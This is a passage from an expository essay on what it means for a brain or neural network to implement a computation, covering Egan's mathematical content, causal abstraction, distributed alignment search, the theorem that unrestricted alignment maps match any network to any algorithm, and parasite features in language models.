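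Other methods had similar problems. The switching rates of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as the firing rate of a cell in the visual system might, although these transistors had no direct role in setting that brightness. According to the paper, this probably reflected differences between stages of the game. During *Pitfall*, a statistical test for influence between parts of the chip missed the known effect of the accumulator, which holds results, on the other registers.

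Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain, which may have more specialised parts and can reorganise itself after damage. But these differences give no reason to think that a few tasks will reveal what a part of a brain does when they fail to do so for a part of the much simpler chip.

### Does the environment help decide the function?

Egan thinks we should describe neural circuits by the mathematical function they compute, without mentioning what the organism uses that function for or where the organism lives. An adder, for example, does the same arithmetic in a games console and in a cash register. Egan's main example comes from David Marr's theory of vision, on which early visual processing computes the *Laplacian of a Gaussian*. The mechanism first blurs the image slightly to remove noise, then measures how sharply the rate of change in brightness varies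 across the image.

Without the blurring, and in one dimension, the calculation is easy to do by hand. For each point, add the brightness of its two neighbours and subtract twice its own:

| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | |

The result changes from positive to negative where the brightness jumps, so the sign change marks an edge. If we connected the same mechanism to a row of microphones, it would compute the same function of loudness, but it would no longer find visual edges. On Egan's view, the mechanism's states represent the numbers that are the function's inputs and outputs. She calls this *mathematical content* and says it follows trivially from the claim that the system computes the function.

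Michael Kirchhoff objects that such functions are idealisations. Real visual input is noisy, so he thinks the function literally describes only the scientist's model. Egan replies that the description is approximately true of the brain and open to revision. She adds that if noise were enough to show that brains don't literally compute, it would show the same about laptops.

This is a good reply, but whether a cell "approximately" computes the Laplacian still depends on the stimuli. A cell has a maximum firing rate, so it will follow the Laplacian only over a limited range of brightness, and how close it comes on average depends on which images we test. Egan's account therefore still needs an input domain, even though it leaves out the environment in which the function is useful.

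Other philosophers, including Shagrir, give representation of the outside world a larger role in computation. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, holds that a physical system computes only if it manipulates representations through a mechanism that responds only to the properties that do the representing. A lock or a light switch goes through a definite series of states but doesn't compute, because its states don't represent anything.

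Maley's example is a moth that hunting bats locate by sound. The louder the sound, the faster cells in the moth's ear fire. At low rates the moth steers away from the source, and at high rates it makes sudden, erratic movements, such as folding its wings. Maley says the firing rate represents how close the bat is, or how loud the sound is. In the wild, a louder sound usually means a closer bat, but a loudspeaker at high volume on the far side of a field would be loud and distant. The firing rate would then represent loudness accurately but not distance. Egan could describe the same function from sound to firing for both the bat and the loudspeaker, whereas anyone who thinks the cells compute distance has to count the loudspeaker as a source of error.

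The two approaches also treat the locust differently. For an image to grow at a constant rate from 10 to 24 degrees, the approaching object would have to slow to less than a fifth of its original speed, and predators rarely attack like that. If the neuron's task is to detect predators, it may not matter which model is right about such images. But such an image is one of the best tests available of which mathematical function the neuron computes, because its size changes while its growth rate stays the same.

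### A domain that nobody chooses

Considering an animal's natural environment rules out some bad choices of inputs for its brain, though it may not settle which inputs are the proper ones. A researcher who wants to know how the retina helps an animal find food should test it with scenes like those in which the animal looks for food. Success with random checkerboards is poor evidence of success with those scenes.

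But researchers still have to decide which environment and which activity count as natural. The locusts in the 1999 experiments came from a laboratory colony, so their own surroundings presumably did not include diving birds. Their wild ancestors both flew in swarms and sat on plants, and the images that reach the eye during these activities are very different. Researchers who collect natural scenes for the retina must similarly decide where to point the camera and how to imitate eye movements. Even Jonas and Kording, who described their three games as "naturalistic" behaviour for the chip, had picked them from four available games because those three reliably produced images.

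Natural stimuli also make it harder to tell which function a circuit computes, because their properties are often correlated. Large images of approaching objects tend to be growing quickly, loud bats tend to be close, and neighbouring points in a scene tend to be equally bright. If two properties always occur together, experimenters cannot distinguish a circuit that responds to one from a circuit that responds to the other. They therefore use artificial stimuli even when they care about natural behaviour. They can learn from an animal's environment which responses matter to it, but to find out how a circuit produces those responses, they often need stimuli that the animal would never encounter.

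## When a neural network implements an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose an account of implementation called causal abstraction, which compares the effects of changing a network with the effects of changing an algorithm. They describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models to make the comparison exact.

### Causal models and interventions

A *causal model* consists of some variables, the values each can take, and a *mechanism* for each variable, which is a rule that gives its value from the values of other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard's main example has four inputs, each 0 or 1, which form two pairs:

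*e₁* = 1 if *x₁* = *x₂*, and 0 otherwise

*e₂* = 1 if *x₃* = *x₄*, and 0 otherwise

*c* = 1 if *e₁* = *e₂*, and 0 otherwise.

The answer *c* is 1 when the digits match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. Psychologists use the same task, with shapes or faces in place of digits, to study abstract thought. People and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

An *intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. If we hold *e₂* at 1, the second pair no longer affects *c*, which is 1 exactly when the first pair is alike.

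A neural network is also a causal model, because each activation is a variable with a rule that determines it. A Turing machine is a causal model too if we treat the cells of its tape as variables, and Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata are as well. Implementation is then a relation between two causal models, one detailed and one simple. Both models are mathematical objects, so a claim about what a brain implements has to start from a mathematical description of the brain.

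Let *τ* be a labelling that turns the values of the network's variables into values of the algorithm's variables, and let *ω* pair interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an *exact transformation* of the network if

*τ*(result of running the network under *i*) = result of running the algorithm under *ω*(*i*)

for every intervention *i* that *ω* covers. This resembles the simple mapping account's second condition, with *i* added. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the equation includes the ordinary match between the two models, and every other intervention adds a counterfactual condition.

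A *constructive abstraction* is a particularly simple kind of exact transformation. We sort the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable in the algorithm, and ignore any left over. Each group has its own rule for turning its activations into a value of the corresponding variable. As in Chalmers's account, separate parts of the computation need separate parts of the system, but here the parts don't have to occupy different regions of space.

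### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote the weights of a small network by hand so that it would do the pairs task. Its first layer contains the two neurons described earlier, with activations max(0, *x₁* − *x₂*) and max(0, *x₂* − *x₁*), and two more that do the same for *x₃* and *x₄*. Let *a* be the size of the difference within the first pair and *b* the size of the difference within the second. The four neurons in the next layer have activations

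max(0, *a* − *b*), max(0, *b* − *a*), *a* and *b*.

The output neuron adds the first two, subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, and replaces a negative total with zero:

output = max(0, |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)).

An output of 0 means "yes", and anything above 0 means "no".

| First pair | Second pair | *a* | *b* | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alike | alike | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
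| alike | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | alike | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

The last two weights have to be negative. If they were +0.99, the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly answer "no". The minus signs appear in the formula for a larger version of the network, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) had worked through earlier.

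To match the network to the algorithm, we let the first two neurons stand for *e₁* and the next two stand for *e₂*. A pair gets the label 1 if its two activations are equal and 0 if they aren't. We ignore the second layer. The table shows that the answers are right for all sixteen inputs, but it doesn't yet show that the network uses the pairs the way the algorithm uses *e₁* and *e₂*.

### Borrowing a value from another input

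To test a group of neurons, we have to set their activations. We could set them to any numbers, but researchers usually take the values from another run of the same network. An *interchange intervention* gives an internal variable the value it would have had on a different input. The input we run the network on is the *base*, and the input that supplies the value is the *source*.

If the base is 0, 1, 0, 1, both pairs differ and the answer is "yes". In the source, 1, 1, 0, 0, the first pair is alike, and the first two neurons are both at 0. We run the network on the base again but hold those two neurons at 0. Then *a* is 0 and *b* is still 1, so the output is 0.01, which means "no". In the algorithm, the same swap changes *e₁* from 0 to 1 while *e₂* stays at 0, so its answer also changes to "no".

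With sixteen possible bases and sixteen sources, there are 256 such tests for each group, and 4,096 for swapping both groups at once. We don't have to run them all, because on binary inputs a group's activations can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). So *a* and *b* are always 0 or 1, whichever activations we swap in. The four rows of the table therefore cover every test, and the algorithm passes them all.

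The network wouldn't always match the algorithm if we could choose the activations freely. Suppose we set both neurons in the first group to 1. They are equal, so we label the first pair as alike. But the next layer adds them, so *a* becomes 2. If the second pair is alike, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network gives "no" where the algorithm gives "yes". No input can cause this error, because *x₁* − *x₂* and *x₂* − *x₁* can't both be positive. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues avoid the error by leaving the label undefined for activations that no input produces.

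*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls such tests *input-restricted*. A borrowed value must come from running the network on some input, either normally or with other input-restricted interventions already made. The second option matters in deeper networks, where we might change a value in the first layer, record the resulting values in the second, and use those in a further test.

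The input domain, *D*, determines which inputs we run and which internal values we may use. A larger domain adds tests. It can also make a group of activations impossible to label, which happens when two inputs produce the same activations in the group but give the algorithm's variable different values.

Even with the values restricted, we can still combine them in new ways. Suppose *D* contains only the eight binary inputs for which the right answer is "yes". A box that always answers "yes" is right on every input in *D*. But we can take the first group's activations from an input whose pairs both differ and use them in a run on an input whose pairs are both alike. The algorithm's answer changes to "no", and so does the network's, although no input in *D* produces that answer. The box still answers "yes", so it fails the test. Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish systems that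 behave identically on every input in the domain.

The domain also can't be too small, because every value of every variable in the algorithm must correspond to something in the network. If the first pair were alike in every input, no activations would get the label "different", and we couldn't match the algorithm to the network. This is the exception to the rule that shrinking a domain never removes a computation.

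### Beyond zeros and ones

The network's inputs don't have to be 0 or 1. Its neurons accept any real numbers, and the question of whether two pairs are alike makes sense for those too. The following calculation isn't Geiger, Harding and Icard's, but it uses only their formula. Suppose that both pairs differ and that *a* is the larger difference. Then

|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*) = 0.01*a* − 1.99*b*,

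which is positive whenever *b* is less than *a*/199. The right answer is "yes", but the network answers "no". For example, if *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.004, the output is 0.01 − 0.00796 = 0.00204. The labels on the two groups are correct even here, since both say "different". The mistake occurs in the later comparison.

How often the network is wrong depends on the domain. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199, the smallest nonzero difference is 1 and the largest is 199, so the network is always right. If they are whole numbers from 0 to 255, one difference can be 1 while the other is 200 or more, and the network is wrong for about one input in 1,300. If they are random numbers between 0 and 1, the two numbers in each pair almost always differ, and the network is wrong about once in 150. Someone who tried a hundred such inputs would have roughly an even chance of seeing no mistake.

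Over all real numbers, the network exactly computes a different function, which outputs "yes" when neither difference is more than 199 times the other. On binary inputs, this function gives the same outputs as the intended one.

Better weights would reduce the problem without removing it. Changing 0.99 to 0.999 moves the limit from 1/199 to 1/1,999, but with exactly 1, the network outputs "yes" for every input. The problem remains because the output changes smoothly. The output must be above zero when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so it will still be above zero when *b* is tiny, although the right answer has changed. Any network with a continuous output read in this way needs a gap between "no difference" and the smallest difference it will be given, much as a logic gate needs a gap between low and high voltages.

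### The wrong input

A LessWrong post, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, gives an even simpler example. A model has two inputs, and its output depends only on the first. Suppose we allow only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). We match the model to an algorithm whose single input passes through a middle variable to the output. We pair the algorithm's input with the model's *second* input. Every intervention on the middle variable then has the effect the algorithm predicts. By the formal definition, the algorithm is a valid abstraction, although it identifies the wrong input as the cause. If we also allow (1, 0), the algorithm no longer matches the model, because it predicts 0 and the model outputs 1.

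One reader of the post suggested that such an explanation should state that it applies only when the two inputs are equal. The author replied that this would make the predictions correct but not the explanation good. Both seem right. With the condition stated, the claim that the network implements the algorithm is true. But someone who wants to know which input drives the output has to vary the two separately, as physiologists had to separate the size of an image from its rate of growth to find out what the locust's neuron responds to.

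### Rotating the activations

In the hand-built network, each of the algorithm's variables has its own neurons. Training rarely produces anything so tidy, and one neuron often contributes to several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that computes AND. It has two neurons,

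*h₁* = 0.94*x₁* − 0.34*x₂*

*h₂* = 0.34*x₁* + 0.94*x₂*,

and it answers "true" if *h₁* + *h₂* is more than 1.8. This happens only when both inputs are 1, which gives a total of 1.88.

The natural match, with *h₁* standing for the first input and *h₂* for the second, fails. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). If we replace the base's first input with the source's, the algorithm computes 1 AND 1 and outputs "true". In the network, the same replacement raises *h₁* from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves *h₂* at 0.94. The total is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

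But the two activations are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we plot (*h₁*, *h₂*) as a point and turn the axes by the same angle, its new coordinates are *x₁* and *x₂*. So we switch to these coordinates, replace the first one with its value on the source, and switch back. The neurons are then at 0.60 and 1.28, the total is 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a re-description a *translation*. It has to be invertible, so that no information is lost and every change to the new coordinates corresponds to a definite change in the network. Under their definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an *abstraction under translation* of the network, meaning that it is a constructive abstraction of the network after some allowed translation. Papers in this literature often call the function that re-describes the network an *alignment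 map*. In the four-place notation, the labelling scheme *L* now includes the alignment map as well as the groups and their labels.

### Searching for a rotation

Nobody can guess the right rotation for a layer of several hundred neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore introduced *distributed alignment search*, which finds one by trial and correction. The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. The search then repeats the following steps:

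1. Run the network on a base and on one or more sources, and rotate the activations in the chosen layer.
2. Replace the coordinates assigned to a variable with their values on a source, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
3. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjust the rotation slightly to make them agree more often.

The network's weights don't change during the search. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version that also sets aside some coordinates for activity irrelevant to the algorithm. In the original method, researchers have to find the number of coordinates for each variable by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) changed the search to learn this number and applied the method to the language model Alpaca.

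The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If the base and the source are always the same input, this is ordinary accuracy. The score is an average, like the fit of a model to a retinal cell, so it depends on how often each input appears in the test.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks with three layers on the pairs task, using a random list of numbers to represent each object. The networks gave the right answer every time, including for objects they hadn't met in training. The researchers then looked for the algorithm that compares each pair separately. These are the scores for a rotation of 16 neurons, beside the scores for two ways of matching variables directly to neurons:

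| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Search through groups of neighbouring neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Guessing would give about 0.50. The trained network matched the algorithm perfectly, but only in its first layer and only after a rotation. The match may decline in later layers because they have already begun to combine the two comparisons into a single answer.

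The researchers also tried an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and leaves all comparisons until the end. It solves the task just as well, so the networks' answers alone could not rule it out, but its scores stayed close to 0.50 in every layer. The interventions therefore ruled it out, at least in this form and under rotations.

These are the best scores from three runs, measured on the same data used to find the rotation. Sutter and colleagues later repeated the experiment with ten runs and separate test data. Direct matches to neurons again generally did worst, and the scores for rotations again fell sharply by the third layer.

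A powerful enough search might find a match that has little to do with what the network learned. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested this by running the search on untrained networks with random weights, which do no better than chance at the task. No rotation raised the score in small networks, but the score did rise when the layer was far larger than the 16 numbers in the input. They conclude that the search can't build new behaviour out of random structure. That conclusion fits the small networks better than the large ones, where the search evidently found usable structure.

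### A relation or its ingredients

A perfect score also doesn't always show what the matched coordinates contain. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used a version of BERT, an early language model, that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car, because every taxi is a car. If the sentences contain "not", the implication runs from the general word to the specific one. People who are not playing instruments are not playing sitars, but they could still be playing another instrument if we know only that they are not playing sitars.

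The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, a rotation matched both variables with a score of 1.00. But the researchers could split the coordinates for the first variable almost perfectly into one part for each word, with scores of 0.97 or 0.98. BERT seemed to store the two words there rather than the relation between them.

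This is possible because the two words determine the relation. Replacing both words with those from another sentence pair also replaces the relation, so the swap has the effect that the algorithm predicts. But when the same check was run on the pairs task, the coordinates for "the first pair is alike" did not contain a separable record of the first object, and scores for that remained at about 0.50. Geiger, Wu and colleagues infer that those networks really had computed the relation. The inference is reasonable for a record that a rotation could reveal, but the test provides less evidence about other ways of storing an object.

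### Which translations to allow

Rotations are a simple kind of translation, and the definition permits others. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes *d₁*, whether the first pair is alike, and *d₂*, the final answer, from the four binary inputs. The circuit computes *d₂* in a single step and copies it to the output, with no variable for whether the second pair is alike.

Such a variable is easy to define, however, because the second pair is alike exactly when *d₁* = *d₂*. Describing the circuit by *d₁* and whether *d₁* equals *d₂* loses no information and gives us the original algorithm with its two separate comparisons. But interventions become more complicated. To set *e₁* to 1, we have to hold *d₁* at 1 and replace the rule for *d₂* with one that compares only the second pair. This amounts to rebuilding part of the circuit, whereas an intervention on the hand-built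 network only sets two activations.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that this circuit implements the algorithm, because we can still use the translation to control the circuit. They accept that many people would disagree, and they think a good explanation may need stricter limits on the translation, especially if it is to predict what happens on new inputs. A common limit is to allow only linear maps such as rotations. This is partly justified because each neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, which can pick out a direction as easily as it can pick out a single neuron. But *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the journal version of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' paper, warns against building the limit into the theory, because some networks may store information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues proved, under a few assumptions, that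 without any limit every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

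## The proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm

If implementation means abstraction under translation, any invertible alignment map may re-describe a network's activations. Sutter and colleagues showed how much this freedom allows. Their theorem states that every algorithm is an abstraction of every network, as far as input-restricted tests can show, provided that five assumptions hold:

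1. We can list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer, without a tie.
4. The network is big enough. Each of the algorithm's variables can have its own neuron, in an order that respects the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
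5. The network solves the task. On every input, it gives the same answer as the algorithm.

The first four conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that an untrained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, satisfies the second with probability 1 if its weights are random real numbers. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

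The requirement that rules algorithms out is that the network and the algorithm agree on every input in the domain, *D*. Suppose a network adds whole numbers, and *D* contains only pairs whose sum is at most 255. Ordinary addition, addition capped at 255 and addition modulo 256 all give the network's answers on these pairs, so the theorem matches the network to every algorithm for any of the three. If *D* also includes the pair 200 and 100, at most one of the three functions still fits. Removing inputs never makes any of the five assumptions false, so a smaller domain allows more algorithms, except where some value of an algorithm's variable no longer occurs.

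Choosing *D* carefully determines which function the network computes, but the theorem does not determine which algorithm the network uses. A network that meets the assumptions and sorts lists of ten whole numbers implements both sorting by repeated search and sorting by splitting and merging.

### Building the map

The proof constructs an alignment map one layer at a time. We can see its main step in the two-neuron AND network from the previous section, which answers "true" if *h₁* + *h₂* is more than 1.8. Let's match this network to an odd algorithm for AND that begins by checking whether the inputs differ:

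*v* = 1 if *x₁* ≠ *x₂*, and 0 otherwise

output = "true" if *v* = 0 and *x₂* = 1, and "false" otherwise.

The algorithm gives the right output for all four inputs, but the network doesn't seem to work this way. Each neuron only takes a weighted sum, and no single cut-off on a weighted sum of two binary digits separates the pairs that differ from the pairs that match.

We first number the inputs 1 to 4 in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). The four inputs produce four different pairs of activations, so a map can replace each pair with the input's number, written twice. For example, the input (0, 1) produces activations of −0.34 and 0.94, which become (2, 2). We let the first coordinate stand for *v*. To read *v* from it, we look up the input with that number and check whether its digits differ.

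Now we take (0, 1) as the base and replace its first coordinate with the one from each possible source:

| Source | New coordinates | *v* | Algorithm's answer | Activations we assign | *h₁* + *h₂* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 | true | 1, 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 1 | false | −0.34, 0.94 | 0.60 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 2) | 1 | false | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | (4, 2) | 0 | true | 1, 2 | 3 |

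When the source is (0, 1), the swap changes nothing. Each of the other three swaps produces a mixture of two numbers that no single input produces, so we can translate it back into any activations we haven't already used. The mixture (4, 2) arises only when *v* comes from (1, 1) and *x₂* from (0, 1). For that combination, the algorithm outputs "true", so we choose activations that add up to more than 1.8. There are twelve mixtures in all and infinitely many activations on each side of 1.8, so we can give each mixture its own activations and keep the map invertible. All sixteen combinations of base and source then have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

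The general proof uses real numbers instead of 1 to 4. It gives each pattern of activations a list of coordinates, each of which identifies the pattern on its own. There are always enough values for the coordinates, because there are more real numbers than patterns that a list of inputs can produce. The spare neuron in each layer records the base. No layer loses information, so we can still tell from the next layer what we swapped, and the construction can continue from there.

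Numbers on real computers have limited precision. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a single neuron can't hold a separate code for every possible sentence, although it could hold one for every sentence in a typical test set. This is another way a small domain makes a match easier.

No linear map could match the AND network to this algorithm. With (0, 1) as the base, swapping from (0, 0) and swapping from (1, 1) must each raise the total by more than 1.2, from 0.60 to above 1.8. The difference between (1, 0) and the base is the sum of the differences between those two inputs and the base, so under a linear map its effect is the sum of their effects. Swapping from (1, 0) would therefore raise the total by more than 2.4, and the network would output "true" where the algorithm outputs "false".

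### Maps that researchers can find

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map for networks that do the pairs task. The identity map matches variables directly to neurons, the linear map is a rotation, and the non-linear map is a ten-layer invertible neural network.

With rotations, scores had dropped by the third layer, but with non-linear maps they were nearly perfect in all three layers, both for the algorithm that makes two separate comparisons and for one that makes only the first comparison separately. Someone using rotations would conclude that the comparisons are easiest to find early in the network, but would not find this pattern with non-linear maps. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. As training went on, simpler maps gradually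 reached higher scores.

The algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The non-linear map was probably too small, in which case the result is not a counterexample to the theorem. Sutter and colleagues checked this map's score on the examples they had used to train it. The score was never above 55% with 1.28 million examples but was over 99% with only 1,000, so the map could apparently memorise a thousand cases but not a million.

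They also measured the distances between the network's representations of different inputs. In the third layer, the smallest distance was about 0.0003 for pairs of inputs with the same results on both comparisons, and about 0.015 for other pairs. The trained network therefore keeps very little information about the objects beyond whether they match. An unlimited map could still use the remaining tiny differences, but one of limited size could not, so the failure is evidence about the network as well as the map.

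Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The task was to predict the name of a recipient. If a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then describes Kristi giving something, the next word after "to" should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

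The four models had between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes. They also matched it to the two smaller models after training, though less accurately. The largest model began to get names right after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before the first step. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

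The theorem concerns networks that solve the task, so these results go beyond it by matching the algorithm to an untrained model that doesn't. The map can still score well because it is tested on runs in which a value has been swapped, and the swap can insert an answer the model would not have given. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the model gives its own wrong answer. A researcher can exclude these matches by first checking that the model does the task without any swaps. This check doesn't exclude the matches in the theorem, because those networks pass it.

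### Names the map had not met

In the main experiment, no sentence appeared in both the training data and the test data, but many names did. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest model with no names shared between the two sets. Even complex maps now failed for the untrained model, but for the trained model the non-linear map was still perfect and the rotation did reasonably well.

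This is the study's clearest difference between a model that has learned the task and one that hasn't. The untrained model's map seems to have relied on particular names, much as the map for the AND network relied on a numbered list of four inputs. A map of that kind doesn't cover a fifth input. The proof supplies a perfect map for any domain we choose in advance, and Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data without learning anything that applies elsewhere.

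The test doesn't completely remove the difficulty the theorem raises. If *D* includes the new names from the start, the theorem still guarantees a perfect map over all of them. The test adds the requirement that somebody find the map without seeing part of the domain. Copeland's ban on labels fitted afterwards had a similar purpose.

### Putnam's labels and the alignment map

The alignment map works because no two inputs produce the same activations, just as Putnam's labels work because a rock never returns to an earlier state. Chalmers had already used this idea of distinct states when he added an input memory, the paper strip in the turnstile example.

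| | Rock | Turnstile with a strip | Network with an unrestricted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mapping uses | the time | the record of past inputs | activations that identify the input |
| What it covers | one run | every sequence of inputs | every input in *D* and every swap of internal values |
| What the system must already do | keep changing | give the right outputs | give the right outputs |

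The theorem's conclusion is close to Putnam's claim that a machine with inputs implements any internal organisation that would produce its behaviour. It is weaker than his claim about rocks, because it applies only to networks that give the right answers on *D*.

Chalmers tried to avoid Putnam's conclusion by requiring separate physical parts that interact correctly from every combination of values. Causal abstraction has a similar requirement, which Putnam's rock would fail. The unrestricted map passes because it determines what counts as changing a part. If we reset the right half of a rock, the laws of physics determine what the left half does next. In the AND network, however, changing the first coordinate from 2 to 4 means changing the activations from (−0.34, 0.94) to (1, 2), a point we chose because the network outputs "true" from there.

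Those activations do cause that answer, as anyone could confirm. The problem is that a counterfactual condition such as "if *v* were 0, the answer would be 'true'" restricts what happens after we set *v* to 0, but not what setting *v* to 0 may involve. To decide where each mixture should go, we had to run the algorithm ourselves. Copeland had made the same complaint about the WordStar wall.

Chalmers's rule that separate components must occupy separate regions of space would exclude the construction. The nearest equivalent for a network is to require that variables match neurons directly. But that would also exclude the rotated AND network, whose two inputs are clearly present once we rotate the axes. Many trained networks probably resemble this one.

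### Limiting the map

Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. We may miss algorithms that a network really uses if we allow only linear maps, but if we allow every map, we can match any network to any algorithm.

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store information along directions in the space of their activations. This lets the tests reject some algorithms, as the odd algorithm for AND shows. But Sutter and colleagues cite work by Róbert Csordás and others, who found that some networks store sequences non-linearly. A researcher who allows only linear maps also can't use them to show that information is stored linearly, because she has already assumed it. She could compare several kinds of map. When Sutter and colleagues used rotations, the results followed the performance of the largest Pythia model. They say this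 inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, though they can't justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may have learned part of the task.

A more flexible reply is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. The Pythia results give this some support. An eight-layer map was enough at every stage of training, but by the end a map with one or two layers did equally well. This suggests that the model had learned to do some of the computation that the map had done earlier in training.

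It is hard to decide how much accuracy justifies a given amount of complexity. Researchers had a similar dispute about *probes*, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can find almost any variable, perhaps because it has memorised the answers. Some researchers measured how well the same probe could learn arbitrary labels, and others plotted accuracy against complexity or counted how many bits it took to describe the probe. According to Sutter and colleagues, nobody settled the dispute. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant information is linear.

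A third option is to accept the theorem's conclusion but deny that it matters much. If a translation only has to let us control the system, as Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say, then the AND network implements the odd algorithm under our map. Someone with the map can set *v* and get the answer she expects, which she couldn't do with Putnam's labels for a rock. But the map doesn't explain how the network computes AND when nobody intervenes.

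This position is consistent and keeps a clear definition of implementation. But if somebody already knows which function the network computes, being told that it implements a particular algorithm adds only that the network has enough neurons and loses no information. Any more specific conclusion has to come from the limits on the map, so a researcher who reports a match should report those limits along with the input domain.

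### Parasite features

Allowing only linear maps doesn't exclude every spurious match either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated properties of a network so that they look like a single variable.

The thought experiment begins with a language model that correctly continues "The key" with "is" and "The keys" with "are". We add one neuron whose value is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does. Yet a linear map can make the subject's gender seem to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

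When we swap one coordinate under a linear map, the new activations are

*h*_new = *h*_base + [*r* · (*h*_source − *h*_base)] *w*,

where *r* is the direction along which the map reads a difference between source and base, and *w* is the direction along which it writes the change. Suppose that the model has just two activations, gender and verb number, and uses "is" when verb number is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). Let the map read along (1, 0), which is gender alone, and write along (1, 1), which is gender and verb number together. With "the man" as base and "the woman" as source, the difference in gender is 2, so the new activations are

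(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1),

and the model continues with "are". All of the effect comes from verb number, but the map has tied it to gender. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*.

A rotation must read and write along the same direction. If that direction lies halfway between gender and verb number, the swap changes verb number by only half the difference in gender. Here it would move from −1 to 0, which isn't far enough. A wider gender difference between the two subjects would move it far enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore prove one theorem for linear maps and another, with stricter conditions, for rotations. Both theorems require one direction that separates two groups of inputs and another that controls the output. The groups must also be compact enough that a swap within one doesn't change the answer. The proofs also rely on the network giving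 the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes.

They then looked for parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights, this made the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number. The result was similar in Qwen2-1.5b, where the best map made the intended verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for a plain rotation. In GPT2-medium, rotations did about as well as the more flexible maps. The researchers leave open whether rotations were finding parasite features there too.

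The agreement result is easy to dismiss, because no one would propose that English verbs agree with gender. Without intervention, the model's output also doesn't match the proposed algorithm's, since the model correctly continues "The woman" with "is".

Their addition result is more troubling. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. One hypothesis, from an existing benchmark for interpretability methods, is that such a model has a variable for carrying a 1. If so, copying that variable's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map seemed to find one.

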